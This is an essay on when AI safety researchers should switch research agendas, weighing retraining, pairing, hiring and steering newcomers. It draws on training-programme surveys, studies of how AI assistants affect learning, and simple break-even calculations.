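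Retrained researchers gain skills before they produce results. In a 2025 survey, 36% of respondents from MATS's two newest cohorts had published something since the fellowship, compared with 73% from the previous two. In an earlier survey, 24% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. Six months is probably too soon for an employer to judge a retrained researcher by their papers.

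Selection could explain much of the high rate at which fellows of AI safety training programmes go on to work in the field. MATS reports that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 now work directly on AI safety or security, and LASR Labs, a similar programme in London, reports 90%, but both programmes choose people who already want such work and seem likely to get it. At the end of ARENA's course, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, and all six had received their offers before the course began. MATS warns that its 2025 survey, with 123 respondents, overrepresents successful alumni. When it asked what had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. An established researcher who changes topic may need the skills but already have some of the other three.

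When MATS selects fellows for experimental work, half of an applicant's score is for research skills. MATS multiplies that half by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it is in a distant one. An applicant with the same mark on every criterion therefore loses 7.5% of their total score for adjacent experience and 20% for distant experience. These multipliers are admissions judgements, and MATS has not shown that they match fellows' later performance. They do suggest that a 20% loss is too high an assumption for a move between neighbouring agendas.

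### Retraining, pairing, hiring and steering

An organization that wants more people on a new agenda can retrain its own staff, pair them with specialists, hire people who already have the skills, or steer newcomers towards the work.

Retraining keeps experienced people in a field that is short of them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a lack of senior researchers to supervise juniors was limiting how many people organizations could take on. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, describes the same shortage. A researcher whose method has failed can still plan a project, spot a weak experiment and supervise a student. Replacing that person with a junior who knows the newer method would probably be a bad exchange.

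Job security may make retraining easier to accept. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes a study of 13,000 American academics by Dashun Wang and colleagues. It found that mathematicians and economists published less after getting tenure because they had branched out into new topics. An employer can't offer tenure to everyone, but it can promise not to judge people on their output while they retrain. Part-time study can also lower the risk. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week course that people take while keeping their jobs. Staff who retrained this way could finish old projects and find out whether they were suited to the new work before giving up the old.

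Pairing newcomers with a specialist can shorten retraining and reduce the lasting loss, but it takes time from specialists, who are already scarce. Suppose a specialist gives up 20% of their output to help newcomers, and this halves each newcomer's lasting loss from 20% to 10%. The team loses more than it gains with one newcomer, but with two it breaks even and also keeps any time saved on retraining. Research training can take a lot of supervision. MATS, for example, has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. An organization with no specialist in the new agenda would first have to borrow or hire one.

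Hiring avoids retraining if the right people are available. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers at more than ten organizations most wanted people who could lead work independently and start quickly. Since they all want the same people, hiring a specialist often deprives another organization of one. The field gains only if the recruit would otherwise have done something less useful. An organization that hires also still has to decide what its existing staff should do.

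Steering newcomers wastes the least expertise, because they have none in the failed method. Programmes can do it by changing what they teach and which mentors they invite. ARENA says that methods can become obsolete within months, and it recently added lessons on AI control and on simpler interpretability tools such as linear probes. One participant asked whether interpretability should take up less of the course, given employers' changing priorities. But steering newcomers doesn't help the people already on the failed agenda, and newcomers take a year or more to become independent researchers. An organization with only a year left would probably do better to hire or pair, and to retrain only those whose skills are very close to the new agenda, while one with ten years has time to do all four.

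### AI assistants and the cost of retraining

If an AI assistant cut retraining time from six months to three, the ratio needed to justify a move would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 with one year left, but only from 1.32 to 1.28 with ten. An assistant that sped up all research equally would not affect the decision, because staying and moving would gain equally. The relevant evidence is therefore how much assistants help with learning and unfamiliar work, not how much they raise productivity in general.

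Using an AI assistant can get in the way of learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 52 software developers did two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations or about concepts averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, depending on how they used it, while those who relied on it to write or fix the code averaged between 24% and 39%. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored higher may have learned more because they were more curious. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. With a current model, developers would probably finish the tasks sooner but would not necessarily learn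 more.

Assistants also seem to help more with moves to nearby fields than to distant ones. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups at a British financial technology company: web analysts, who regularly wrote articles for its website, marketing staff, and technical staff (data scientists and software developers). Each group outlined an article and then wrote it. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that with AI, all three groups produced equally good outlines. The marketing staff also matched the analysts at writing, but the technical staff did not. They often made the AI's drafts worse, for example by cutting invitations to customers that they thought unnecessary. Writing one article is far simpler than a research project, but researchers new to a field could have a similar problem if they can't recognize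 good work there and so can't tell when to overrule the assistant.

Researchers who switch topics may need only modest knowledge of the new one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming assistant, Claude Code. Users who seemed to be novices at a task achieved a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users ranging from intermediate to expert. If research works the same way, the first months of retraining bring most of the benefit, and the lasting loss from switching may be small. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session could have made its user look more expert.

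Over the last three ARENA courses, participants' estimate of how long the interpretability week would take by self-study fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then to 2.4, which is weak evidence that learning alone has become easier. Better AI tutors could explain the fall, but so could changes in the material or in who took the course.

Publication records give mixed evidence on whether more scientists are changing topic. Nee and colleagues found no systematic change after 2022. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), Zheng, Hong and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. They found that 35.5% published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4% in 2022. Average pivot size, on their version of the measure, rose from 0.226 to 0.242, barely above its 2011 level. The rise was clearest among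 senior scientists, who have the most existing expertise to move away from. Scientists whose papers showed strong signs of AI writing already explored more than others before 2023. The gap then widened, which is consistent with AI helping people explore, but Zheng and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it does.

A study published in *Nature* in January 2026 had a less encouraging result for science as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), including the sociologist James Evans, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. But when the team mapped papers by topic, groups of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range than groups of other papers. Research that used AI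 was concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

Both results can be true. If ten researchers with ten different specialities all take up the same data-rich topic, each becomes broader while their combined work becomes more concentrated. The studies also measure different things. Most of the AI in the *Nature* study was older machine learning used to analyse data, so the study is weak evidence about whether a chatbot can teach someone a new field. It also left out computer science, where most technical alignment research belongs.

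Other evidence suggests that the narrowing is not inevitable. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) report that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, increased basic research on proteins of previously unknown structure by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 2.5 million papers from five disciplines and found no clear break in topic diversity after 2022. Computer science had become steadily less diverse, but the decline began well before chatbots, as researchers concentrated on deep learning.

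A team's composition may affect how much it gains from AI. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied who did what in 117,211 papers. After the release of ChatGPT, members of newly formed teams took on narrower sets of tasks, with less overlap between members. Teams whose members had all worked together before changed much less. An intact team that is moved to a new agenda may therefore keep its old habits, and adding a few new people could help.

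### The case for moving slowly

The losses from switching accumulate when researchers move often. A researcher who changes agenda every two years and retrains for six months each time spends a quarter of their career retraining. If they also have a lasting 20% loss in productivity, they achieve 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of what a specialist would, so the agendas they choose have to be about 1.7 times as valuable as the one they could have stayed on. They may also never know any topic well enough to notice what its specialists have missed. AI could add to the problem. *The unintended consequences of large language models* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that when scientists can work faster, each hour spent polishing a paper displaces more work on other projects, so they have a reason to move on sooner.

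Researchers may herd into the same popular alternative after a negative result because they all hear about it at the same time. If they all apply the break-even rule to that alternative, most of them will overestimate what they can add. The right *v*(new) is the value of one more person, which can be far below the average. Suppose ten people on an agenda produce 20 units of value a year, or 2 each, and an eleventh would raise the total to 20.5. Someone who still produces 1 unit a year on their old agenda would move if they used the average, which gives a ratio of 2, but the correct ratio is 0.5. Retraining would also take longer if too many newcomers needed help from the same few specialists. Organizations could avoid some of this by telling one another where they plan to send people.

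Abandoned agendas sometimes revive. Neural networks were unfashionable before they became dominant in machine learning, and in 2026 some interpretability researchers went back to studying single neurons. This is one reason to tolerate a few people who refuse to leave a failed method, but keeping good records takes less work and also makes it easier to return to the method later. Suppose ten people leave an agenda and each spends two weeks writing down what they tried and tidying their code, which takes about 0.4 years of work. If there is a 20% chance that five researchers will later need the method, and the records would save each of them six months, the expected saving is 0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.5 years. This small margin disappears if the records leave out what researchers can learn only through practice, but it grows if the records also keep other groups from repeating the failure.
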